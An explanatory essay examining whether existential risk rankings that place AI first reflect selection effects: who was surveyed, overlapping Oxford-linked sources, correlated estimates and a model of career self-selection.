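# Selection effects in existential risk rankings: does AI come first because of who was asked?

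## What is an existential risk ranking, and how can the choice of respondents distort it?

An existential risk ranking orders several threats to humanity by their estimated probability. The usual candidates are artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. People who want to reduce these dangers consult such rankings when deciding where to work or donate.

The best-known ranking comes from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford. Four of its rows show the pattern, each giving Ord's probability that a particular threat destroys humanity's long-term prospects within the next hundred years.

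| Threat | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human goals | 10% (1 in 10) |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% (1 in 30) |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| Climate change | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |

Ord puts the total existential risk from all causes at about one in six, and AI accounts for more than half of that. He estimates the risk from AI to be three times the risk from engineered pandemics and a hundred times the risk from nuclear war.

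### Where the numbers come from

All four figures are judgements, because humanity has never gone extinct and there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the research and explains that firm probabilities are out of reach because the events are extremely rare or unprecedented, and some scenarios involve several interacting disasters. Asteroid risk is easier to estimate because astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids, whereas AI and engineered diseases offer nothing comparable to track. The review reports a 1 in 120,000 chance that an asteroid wider than a kilometre will hit the Earth this century.

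Records of smaller disasters give only limited help in estimating extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal uses the example of terrorism, for which researchers have death tolls from more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years. The tolls follow a regular curve, and extending it to cover the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this result very seriously, because the data span three powers of ten and the extension covers seven more.

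Ord offers his figures as the right order of magnitude and writes that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA found even that surprisingly confident. Errors within Ord's margin could change the ranking. Dividing the AI figure by three and multiplying the pandemic figure by three makes the two swap places. The same adjustment to AI and nuclear war leaves AI ahead, by 3.3% to 0.3%.

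### What the estimates are estimates of

Rankings use terms that are easy to confuse. Extinction is the death of all humans, although some studies define it slightly more loosely. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, also counted a fall in population to below 5,000. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a dystopia that never ends as such losses. A plague that killed most people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt civilisation.

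A global catastrophe is a disaster that does serious harm across the world, whether or not it ends in extinction. Studies set different thresholds for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths and another of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people today. A war that killed 100 million people would count only under the first.

Ranking threats by risk of catastrophe rather than extinction can change which one comes first. The XPT's participants included superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting contests, mostly on short-term questions. Hadshar reports, in a summary written with the Institute, that these forecasters ranked nuclear war above AI as a cause of global catastrophe but below it as a cause of extinction. A row that covers more kinds of disaster will also tend to get a higher number. MichaelA lists five kinds of AI disaster, from a system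 that seizes power to one that destabilises nuclear strategy, and could not tell how many of them Ord's 10% covers.

### How researchers collect the estimates

Ord's table records his own judgement, but many other rankings come from elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from people. The simplest form is a questionnaire with defined outcomes and dates. The XPT added months of discussion and rewards for accuracy.

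The way a survey asks for probabilities can change the answers enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the Institute gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, before asking them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. titotal, who recounts the experiment, attributes the change to anchoring, the tendency to drift towards numbers already in mind. The two sets of answers differ by a factor of more than half a million, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of several hundred or more. Yet the AI figure changed little relative to the total, from two-fifths of it in the first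 format to half in the second.

Researchers usually report the median, the answer with half the respondents above it and half below. Estimates of the probability of disaster bunch near zero but can run up to 100%, so a few very high answers pull the mean far above what a typical respondent thinks. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is almost 22%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over humanity's future. The 1,321 who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

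Using the median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but it does not correct for the bias that arises when people with extreme views are more likely to be in the sample.

### Three points at which selection enters

A selection effect is a difference between a sample and the group it is taken to represent, caused by how people came to be in the sample. In a risk survey it can arise when people choose a field, when researchers decide whom to ask, and when the people asked decide whether to answer.

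Self-selection occurs when people's existing views affect which field, audience or sample they join. It starts with the choice of field. People who are frightened of dogs seldom become vets, so a poll of vets would make dogs seem less frightening than most people find them. In polls about AI risk, self-selection can push estimates up or down. Somebody who thinks AI could end humanity has a strong reason to take a job in AI safety, so a poll of AI safety researchers will over-represent that belief. The same belief might keep a person from joining a company that builds AI, and Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that career selection could therefore lower the estimates of AI researchers.

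The result also depends on who is asked. A town council that wants to know whether residents would pay for a new swimming pool will find strong support if it asks people leaving the old one. Kestin and Soares polled a similarly selected group, the audience for a Harvard talk by Soares on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median listener put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' figure. Some of that gap has other causes. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they ran their poll more than two years after the survey of researchers, following much progress in AI. Still, an evening talk on that book was unlikely to attract a representative sample of Boston residents. Listeners' estimates before the talk did not vary significantly with how much they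 had already read or heard about the subject.

Last, non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who don't. For example, a restaurant can hand a feedback card to every diner and hear mainly from those who loved or hated the meal. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) was an early survey on when machines would match humans at most jobs. A keynote speaker at one of the conferences it covered refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire" and said that it showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI. If many sceptics reacted that way, the survey would have missed people who thought such machines unlikely.

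Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether the people who hadn't answered their survey held different views. They picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to reply. Three did, and none expected machine intelligence to arrive unusually late. That is mildly reassuring, but three people can't settle much, and the question was about when machine intelligence would arrive rather than how dangerous it would be.

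### Level and order

If selection effects had inflated every figure in Ord's table tenfold, the corrected figures would be 1% for AI, 0.33% for engineered pandemics and 0.01% each for nuclear war and climate change. The level of the original estimates, meaning how high they are, would have been badly wrong (10% for AI instead of 1%), but the order of the threats would be the same.

So a complaint that the respondents were a gloomy lot counts against the level and leaves the order alone. To threaten AI's first place, selection has to raise the AI estimate by more than it raises the others. A single ratio captures this. Differential inflation is the factor by which selection raises the AI estimate, divided by the factor by which it raises the estimate for another threat:

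differential inflation = (AI estimate in the sample ÷ AI estimate in the whole group) ÷ (rival's estimate in the sample ÷ rival's estimate in the whole group)

A value of 1 means that selection has not affected the comparison. Selection has raised AI's position relative to the rival risk if the value is above 1, and lowered it if the value is below 1.

In an invented survey, conference-goers give AI 8% and pandemics 2%, so AI leads by a factor of four. The table shows two ways the whole profession might have answered.

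| | Conference sample | Whole profession, case A | Whole profession, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 8% | 0.8% (sample 10 times too high) | 0.4% (sample 20 times too high) |
| Pandemics | 2% | 0.4% (sample 5 times too high) | 1% (sample twice too high) |
| Differential inflation | | 2 | 10 |
| Ranked first | AI | AI | Pandemics |

In case A, the distortion favours AI, but AI stays first because a differential inflation of 2 only halves its fourfold lead. In case B, the differential inflation is 10, which is larger than the lead, so the order reverses. In general, AI loses first place only when the differential inflation exceeds its lead in the sample.

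Real figures show how much can depend on which risk AI is compared with. Hadshar sets Ord's estimates beside the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. Ord's estimate is about 26 times higher for AI but only about 1.4 times higher for nuclear war. With the superforecasters as the baseline, the differential inflation against nuclear war is roughly 19. AI comes first in both sets of estimates, but its lead over nuclear war is a hundredfold in Ord's and fivefold in the superforecasters'. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between these risks, but for AI and nuclear war they agree on the order and not much on the ratio.

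The distortion runs the other way when AI is compared with engineered pandemics. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 330 times the superforecasters', so his table shows a smaller lead for AI than their estimates do. Selection cannot explain all of these gaps, because Ord was also estimating a broader outcome over a longer period and had his own arguments.

Some respondents' worry is general and raises their estimates for every risk, so it tends not to change the ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that XPT participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for biological threats and nuclear weapons. A sample full of such people would give estimates that are too high across the board. The Institute also found that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear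 war. This may not show a distortion specific to AI, because the Institute measured the gaps in percentage points, and the largest estimates will often show the largest gaps in points whatever selection has done to the order. A fall from 10% to 5% is five points and a factor of two, while a fall from 0.1% to 0.01% is less than a tenth of a point and a factor of ten.

### What agreement in a selected sample is worth

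A selected sample may still be right. Suppose a hundred people in a room all rank AI as the gravest threat, and nobody who disagreed would have come. Their agreement is about equally likely whether the threat is grave or trivial, so it gives an outsider almost no reason to move towards their view, and no reason to move away from it.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when respondents copy each other. titotal describes how one prominent thinker's estimate of 5% can become the respectable middle position as colleagues defer to it, so that a single guess looks like the field's consensus.

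An outsider can still judge the reasons behind a ranking without knowing who was asked. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explains that he did not rate nuclear war higher partly because, with the arsenals of the time, there was no scientifically known way for an all-out war to cause human extinction. A sceptic can check that claim against research on how smoke from a nuclear war would affect sunlight and harvests.

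It is often hard to tell selection from learning. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This pattern could appear because worried people choose to read about safety, or because people who read about it find good reason to worry.

Forecasting records so far also don't show whose estimates of existential risk are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-run XPT questions that resolved first and their beliefs about existential risk.

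## Who produced the rankings that put AI first?

Most of the rankings that put AI first go back to one research group, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. Its staff ran a survey in 2008 and helped write a widely reported study in 2015, and Ord worked there too. Later authors have often reused those numbers instead of collecting new ones.

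### An Oxford conference in 2008

In July 2008 FHI held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks and gave the participants an informal questionnaire about the chance of different disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom published the median best guesses in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

| Threat | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
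| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | | | 19% |

AI only tied for first place as a cause of extinction, one percentage point above war. It shared the top figure with weapons made by molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building machines atom by atom. As a cause of a million deaths, AI came seventh out of eight. The participants gave AI the same 5% for a billion deaths as for extinction, while their figure for nuclear war was ten times lower for extinction than for a billion deaths. So they seem to have ranked AI high because they believed an AI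 disaster would leave no survivors, not because they thought such a disaster was especially likely.

The questionnaire had no row for climate change, although one of the talks was about it. Several participants wrote in climate disasters when invited to add other threats, but the survey produced no probability for those disasters. It therefore can't show that anyone ranked AI above climate change.

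Sandberg and Bostrom also dropped blank answers, and they warned that some blanks might have meant zero. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and four more leave the question blank because they find the idea absurd. The median of the written answers is 5%, but it falls to 1% if the blanks count as zeros. In 2008 people were probably more likely to dismiss superintelligent AI as absurd than war, so dropping the blanks may have raised AI's position, though the medians alone don't show by how much.

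Defenders of the survey say AI enthusiasts did not fill the sample, because most people at the conference worked on something else. The schedule supports this, since only one of the 21 talks was mainly about AI. Two were about nuclear weapons, two about comets and asteroids, and two about disease and biotechnology. But Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people answered or what their fields were, and the audience may have differed from the speakers.

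The reply also leaves two problems unresolved. An astronomer who spends a weekend discussing the end of civilisation probably worries about it more than most astronomers do, which would raise the answers for every threat. Specialists in other fields may also have taken their view of AI from the only talk on it, given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of the view that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. If they did, the survey counted his opinion several times.

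### From placeholders to Ord's table

The estimate for climate change comes from *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), written by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong and published by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity. Pamlin managed the project for the Foundation, and Armstrong was a researcher at FHI. They estimated the chance of what they called an infinite impact, meaning either the end of all human life or a collapse into great suffering with no recovery. They described their probabilities as placeholders that they hoped to refine through expert elicitation and simulations.

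Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) put the existential risk over the next hundred years at 0.01% from climate change, 0.005% from nuclear war and 0 to 10% from AI, according to a database of estimates by Aird (2020). AI could therefore rank anywhere from last to first, where its risk would be a thousand times that of climate change. Armstrong himself seems to have been much more pessimistic, since Aird also lists a 2014 interview in which he put the chance of humanity not surviving AI at between a third and a half, though he said the number fluctuated a lot.

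Pamlin and Armstrong give a low figure for nuclear war, 0.005%, even though they cite estimates of around 10% for a nuclear conflict in the next century or so. Together, these numbers imply that only about one such war in 2,000 would end civilisation for good. The low figure therefore depends almost entirely on what happens after the war, which climate modellers and crop scientists know more about than philosophers do.

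Pamlin and Armstrong thank 23 people for their input, including the publisher of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a pricing actuary from the insurer Munich Re and a climate economist from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Seven of the 23, including Ord and Sandberg, worked at FHI. But the two workshops behind the report discussed which risks belonged on the list, so we can infer little about the probabilities from the variety of the guests. The report covers current risks before emerging ones such as AI, which led the International Business Times to report that climate change and nuclear war topped the list. Newspaper readers may therefore have come away with a different ranking.

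Ord's table, five years later, contains only his own estimates. In a passage from *The Precipice*, reproduced in *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI*, he explains how he reached his figure for AI. He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, a one in two chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive in the coming century. His final figure of 10% implies roughly a one in five chance of existential catastrophe if such AI arrives.

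Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Ord's estimate relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, whose opinions may be a poor guide to existential risk. But Ord says he took the timing from the experts, while the one in five is his own judgement, which affects the estimate just as much.

Ord adds that a sceptic who put the risk from AI at 1 in 100 would not be very far from him, because modest evidence could move a person from one figure to the other and either would make AI a global priority. The difference doesn't affect whether AI deserves attention, but it does affect the ranking, because AI would drop below engineered pandemics at 1 in 100.

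Ord's estimates for climate change and nuclear war also cover only the direct danger. Aird quotes a rough guess by Ord that total existential risk would fall by 0.1 to 1 percentage points if climate change stopped being a problem, partly because international tensions would ease. The upper figure is ten times the climate change estimate in Ord's table, but a tenth of his estimate for AI.

| | 2008 survey | Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Ord, 2020 |
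|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 0–10% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology | 5% (weapons) | 0.01% | part of a 2% row for other human-made risks |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Climate change | no row | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The outcomes and periods differ slightly. Nanotechnology ranked equal with AI in 2008 but had fallen far behind by 2015. That could mean people at FHI revise their views when a technology fails to arrive, or that their rankings of speculative technologies were never very stable. AI's lead over nuclear war also grew. The conference audience in 2008 put the risk from AI at five times the risk from nuclear war, and Ord later put it at a hundred times. The superforecasters in the XPT also put it at five times, so on this comparison the conference audience was closer to them than Ord was.

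### Tables built from older tables

Michael Aird, who compiled the 2020 database, is the MichaelA who doubted Ord's margins of error. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* he also worried that others would anchor on Ord's figures. His database suggests how small the pool of estimators was. Of its nine entries for the overall risk from AI, four come from FHI (the 2008 survey, the 2015 report, Armstrong's interview and Ord's book) and three from AI safety researchers. The other two are a survey of machine learning researchers and a reply to Ord.

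Some of these people put little weight on their own numbers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said of his estimate, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." Another, Rohin Shah, described a figure of about 5% as his opinion before taking other people's views into account. Taking those views into account is sensible, but a table that lists Shah's adjusted figure alongside the estimates that influenced it counts some people's opinions twice.

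In his reply to Ord, James Fodor argued that the estimates in *The Precipice* were wildly inflated. He put the existential risk from AI at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's figure, and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, more than 16,000 times lower than Ord's. Fodor's estimate for AI was therefore 250 times his estimate for pandemics, while Ord's was only 3 times. Fodor's two figures measure slightly different outcomes, and he asked readers not to take them very seriously. Even so, they show that someone can reject the size of Ord's estimates and still rank AI above engineered pandemics.

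One entry gives nuclear war a higher figure than Ord gives AI. David Denkenberger works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after catastrophes such as a nuclear winter. His 2018 model estimates that nuclear war reduces humanity's long-term potential by about 0.29% a year in expectation. Over a century at that rate, the loss would be about 25%, compared with Ord's 10% for AI. The model's estimate of the damage a war would do comes from a questionnaire Denkenberger sent to 31 researchers. Seven answered, including Denkenberger himself. Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051% a year, or about 5% over a century. Expected loss of potential is a broader measure than the chance of an existential catastrophe, so neither result can be added to Ord's table without adjustment. Still, the highest estimate for nuclear war came from someone who works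 on surviving it, which may reflect a selection effect.

Newer comparisons add few new estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 Cambridge review, which covers causes of extinction from asteroids to physics experiments, takes its overall figures from Ord and the 2008 survey, and uses the survey by Grace and colleagues for AI, without collecting any new estimates. He notes that Ord's total of one in six is similar to the 19% from 2008. He also reports the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism that Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. If Thorstad is right, AI's lead would be wider.

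*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI risk and economic growth, compares Ord's table with forecasts from Metaculus, a website that aggregates its users' predictions. As of March 2026, the mean Metaculus forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, including about three percentage points from AI. AI makes up 60% of the total risk in both sets of estimates, although Ord's total is more than three times as high. The comparison treats Ord's one in six as a probability of extinction by 2100, although his definition is broader.

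### How many independent sources?

Laid out by origin, the rankings overlap heavily.

| Ranking | Whose estimates | Ties to FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants | FHI held the conference and employed both |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | The two authors | Armstrong worked there, as did seven of the people they thank |
| Ord, 2020 | Ord | Worked there, co-wrote a talk at the 2008 conference and gave input to the 2015 report |
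| ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025 | Ord and the 2008 survey | Formerly a manager there, and gave input to the 2015 report |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, 2025 | Metaculus users and Ord | Takes one of its two sets of figures from Ord |

These five can fairly be counted as two sources, FHI's circle and Metaculus, or three if the conference participants are counted separately. Ord's total matches the 2008 survey's, but this only weakly confirms either figure, because Ord worked with the people who ran the survey and very probably knew its result.

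The same thing happens with single numbers. The author of *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a forum post, used to tell people that humanity had about a 10% chance of going extinct within a century, and listed four sources for it:

- the 2008 survey, with its 19%
- the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year
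- a 2018 article in *Vox* that cited the 2008 survey
- a 2016 report, partly by FHI, that cited the survey and the Stern Review

Two sources remain once the citations are excluded, and one of them, Stern's extinction rate, was never an estimate. The researcher SJ Beard explained that Stern needed a reason to value future welfare slightly less than present welfare, and picked the highest rate that would not look alarmist. Aird left Stern's number out of his database for the same reason.

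Ten estimates that draw on one another carry less weight than ten separate ones because averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. If one forecaster guesses too high and another too low for unrelated reasons, the mistakes tend to cancel. If all ten read the same flawed argument, all ten err in the same direction and the average keeps the error. When every pair of forecasters has errors with correlation r, the average of n estimates is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

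effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between estimates is 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, ten estimates give as much information as 1.8 independent ones. A thousand would give as much as just under two, so adding more people from the same circle soon stops helping.

FHI's staff had many opportunities to influence each other. A photograph Sandberg took in 2014 shows an office whiteboard with estimates of the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years. Anyone adding an estimate could see the ones already there.

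Language models agree even more closely. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, the same as Ord's figure, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Human experts' answers vary much more. Developers train these models on overlapping collections of text, so the 241 answers are far from independent.

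The problem is worse for AI than for most other threats, because there is less evidence that could lead estimators away from a shared view. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards. Every source on AI relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, compared with 45% of sources overall. Researchers have estimated the risk from asteroids, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war partly from past events or near misses. Beard and colleagues add that people surveyed at a conference can influence one another's answers, and that anonymous polling may not solve this in a close-knit field. They recommend using structured methods more, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts typically give estimates anonymously, see the group's reasons and revise.

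The field's publications show how close-knit it is. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) examined 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. Many of the most productive authors worked at four organisations: FHI (since closed), ALLFED, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 60% of the publications. By citations and similar measures, the three most influential researchers were Bostrom, Ord and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, all of whom had a part in the programme of the 2008 conference.

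Jehn and colleagues found that AI was the largest topic, with climate change close behind, and that nuclear war did not form a cluster of its own. The search picked up only documents that use the field's own terms, and a specialist on deterrence can spend a career on nuclear weapons without writing "existential risk", so the lack of a cluster doesn't mean that few people study nuclear war. But a person who learns about the threats from this literature will read a lot about AI and comparatively little by nuclear specialists.

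Funding also connects the organisations. Cremer and Kemp report that Elon Musk gave money to FHI and that Open Philanthropy, a funder set up by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, gave it more than $14 million. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, about twice what it had given to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. A funder that ranks AI first creates jobs for people who agree, so funding can affect who makes the estimates, even if no grant depends on what anyone estimates. But the researchers' arguments could also have persuaded the funder to prioritise AI.

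### Is the field too narrow?

Cremer and Kemp worked in the field they criticised, Cremer at FHI and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They argue that the field grew up around a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: that transforming humans into more capable beings is valuable (transhumanism), that we should seek the greatest total well-being, including that of people who don't yet exist (total utilitarianism), and that the effects of our choices on the far future often matter most (strong longtermism). Few people hold all three, but Cremer and Kemp think researchers clustered in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area have built them into the definition of existential risk.

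A narrow set of values does not by itself make a probability wrong, and Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view is not necessarily mistaken. Their more damaging point is that researchers who ask whether each threat could kill everyone need a complete story of how that would happen, and evidence constrains some of these stories more than others. Decades of data limit what researchers can plausibly claim about climate change, but little limits what they can imagine about an AI that nobody has built. The speculative threat ranks higher because nobody can rule its story out. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field searching for one all-destroying hazard "will end up writing science fiction".

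This argument concerns the order of the risks, unlike a complaint about gloomy respondents, because it gives a reason why the field's method would inflate AI more than climate change. Ord partly concedes the premise, since he calls AI the most speculative case for a major risk in his book. Cremer and Kemp would ask how much each process adds to the overall danger, including by weakening food supplies or setting off conflicts. That would make climate change look more dangerous, because it does much of its damage in combination with other things. However, they don't give figures of their own, and even with Ord's own guess at its indirect effects, climate change remained well below AI.

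A fair reply to the argument about evidence is that good data can justify a lower risk estimate. If research shows that warming is very unlikely to kill everyone, the estimate for warming should fall, while an unfamiliar technology without such research should keep a wider range of possible outcomes, including bad ones. But the lack of data can't justify confidently choosing 10% over 1%.

Some readers of the paper argued that people with many different worldviews would reach similar conclusions, as long as they thought that the future held most of what matters and that people alive today had a duty to protect it. They also suspected that disagreements about existential risk come more from different expectations about the future than from different definitions. Others saw no harm in longtermists dominating one small field when people with other values dominate much larger ones. That is a reasonable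 defence of the field's right to its priorities, but it does little to support its probability estimates, because specialising in a set of values doesn't make people better forecasters.

More researchers may also have doubts of this kind than voice them. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer writes that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors through disagreements over the paper, including over whether effective altruist funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. This is one side's account of the dispute. But if other researchers feared similar losses, some with low estimates for AI may have kept quiet or left, which would make the published figures look more unanimous than the field was.

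### Rankings from elsewhere

Few people outside these circles have published separate probabilities of existential catastrophe for several threats. Some well-known older estimates give only the total risk, without ranking the threats. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over five centuries at about 30% in 1996, and in 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century.

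Lists that order the risks differently often measure something other than extinction. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, another Oxford group, ranked threats by their chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity. According to Gizmodo, it placed nuclear war and pandemics among the likeliest, followed by a group that included climate change and AI. AI didn't lead this ranking even though it came from within the Oxford network, which fits the pattern in the 2008 survey that AI ranks higher when the question is about extinction.

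The Global Challenges Foundation has since turned to other experts. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth's Stability, New Report Warns* lists the climate scientist Johan Rockström and two other environmental researchers as co-authors of one of the Foundation's later reports. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) labels catastrophic climate change "Risk 1". But the 2015 list also began with climate change while giving AI the highest possible figure, so a risk's place in a numbered list need not reflect its probability. The 2026 label therefore doesn't establish that Earth scientists overturned FHI's order.

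A RAND Corporation centre that advises on homeland security published an assessment of global catastrophic risks in 2024, but the assessment covers only the next thirty years. The World Economic Forum surveys a far broader group about global risks every year, though it asks about severity over the next decade, not about extinction. The XPT comes closest to an independent test, because superforecasters and specialists in several threats answered the same questions about extinction.

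## Do people who work on AI risk give high estimates because worry brought them there?

If worry about AI leads people into AI safety jobs, their estimates of AI risk will be higher than other people's. A simple model shows roughly how far this could raise the estimates for AI above those for the other threats.

### A model of who joins

Suppose a large population rates AI and nuclear war as equally likely, on average, to cause human extinction, but individual estimates range over many powers of ten. Such a wide range is easier to handle with base-ten logarithms, which turn 1% into −2 and 0.1% into −3. Suppose also that the logarithms of the AI estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on −3, with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of people put AI between 0.01% and 1%. The logarithms of the nuclear estimates follow the same distribution, and the two correlate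 at 0.5, so people who worry about one threat tend to worry about the other.

Now suppose that everyone who puts AI above 1% goes to work on AI risk, and nobody else does. About 16% of the population clears that bar. On a bell curve, the people more than one standard deviation above the average are 1.525 standard deviations above it on average. With a correlation of 0.5, they are only half as far above the average on nuclear war:

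AI: −3 + 1.525 = −1.475, or about 3.4%

nuclear war: −3 + 0.5 × 1.525 = −2.237, or about 0.6%

These are geometric means, which come from averaging the logarithms and converting the result back into a percentage. The joiners rate AI almost six times as dangerous as nuclear war, although the population they came from rated the two equally. Since there was no lead to begin with, this factor of six is the differential inflation, and it depends on the correlation:

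AI's lead among joiners = 10^(1.525 × (1 − correlation))

| Correlation between the two estimates | Joiners' AI estimate | Joiners' nuclear estimate | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 34 times |
| 0.25 | 3.4% | 0.24% | 14 times |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.6% | 5.8 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.4 times |
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 2.4% | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.4% | none |

In every row, the joiners' AI estimate is 34 times the population's. But AI's false lead shrinks as the correlation rises, and it disappears if the people who worry about AI worry to the same degree about every other risk. The XPT's participants showed some of this general worry, so the top row probably makes the ranking look less reliable than it is.

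Surveying only people in the field would underestimate the correlation between the two estimates, because everyone there already has a high AI estimate and there is little variation left to measure. In this model, a correlation of 0.5 in the population falls to about 0.25 among the joiners. A researcher who put 0.25 into the formula would conclude that selection had given AI a fourteenfold lead, when the real lead was sixfold.

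AI's lead also depends on how high someone's risk estimate must be for them to join the field. If only people with estimates above 10% joined, the lead would grow to about fifteenfold. But people also take jobs because of the salary, the city or a friend who already works there. If half the staff joined for reasons unrelated to their views, the lead would fall from 5.8-fold to 2.4-fold.

The model applies equally to nuclear war. If people joined a nuclear risk institute only when they put nuclear war above 1%, its staff would give 3.4% for nuclear war and 0.6% for AI. If each threat's estimate came from its own specialists, the two would tie at 3.4%. And if people joined a general field because they were worried about any threat, selection would raise both estimates equally. The XPT's general existential risk experts are probably closer to that case than AI safety researchers are. The false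 lead therefore comes from taking every estimate from people who joined their field because of one of the threats being compared.

### What the field reports about itself

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about advanced AI. The recipients worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, Open Philanthropy and an academic centre at Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers from the 44 people who replied were 20% and 30%, respectively.

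These numbers are high, but Bensinger had expected more agreement. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his first question. Only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group did.

The answers also varied a lot by employer. On the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted, the median answer was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among respondents who named another employer. All of these people had chosen to work on AI risk, so worry about AI in general can't explain the difference. People may have picked the organisation that matched their level of worry, or colleagues may have influenced each other.

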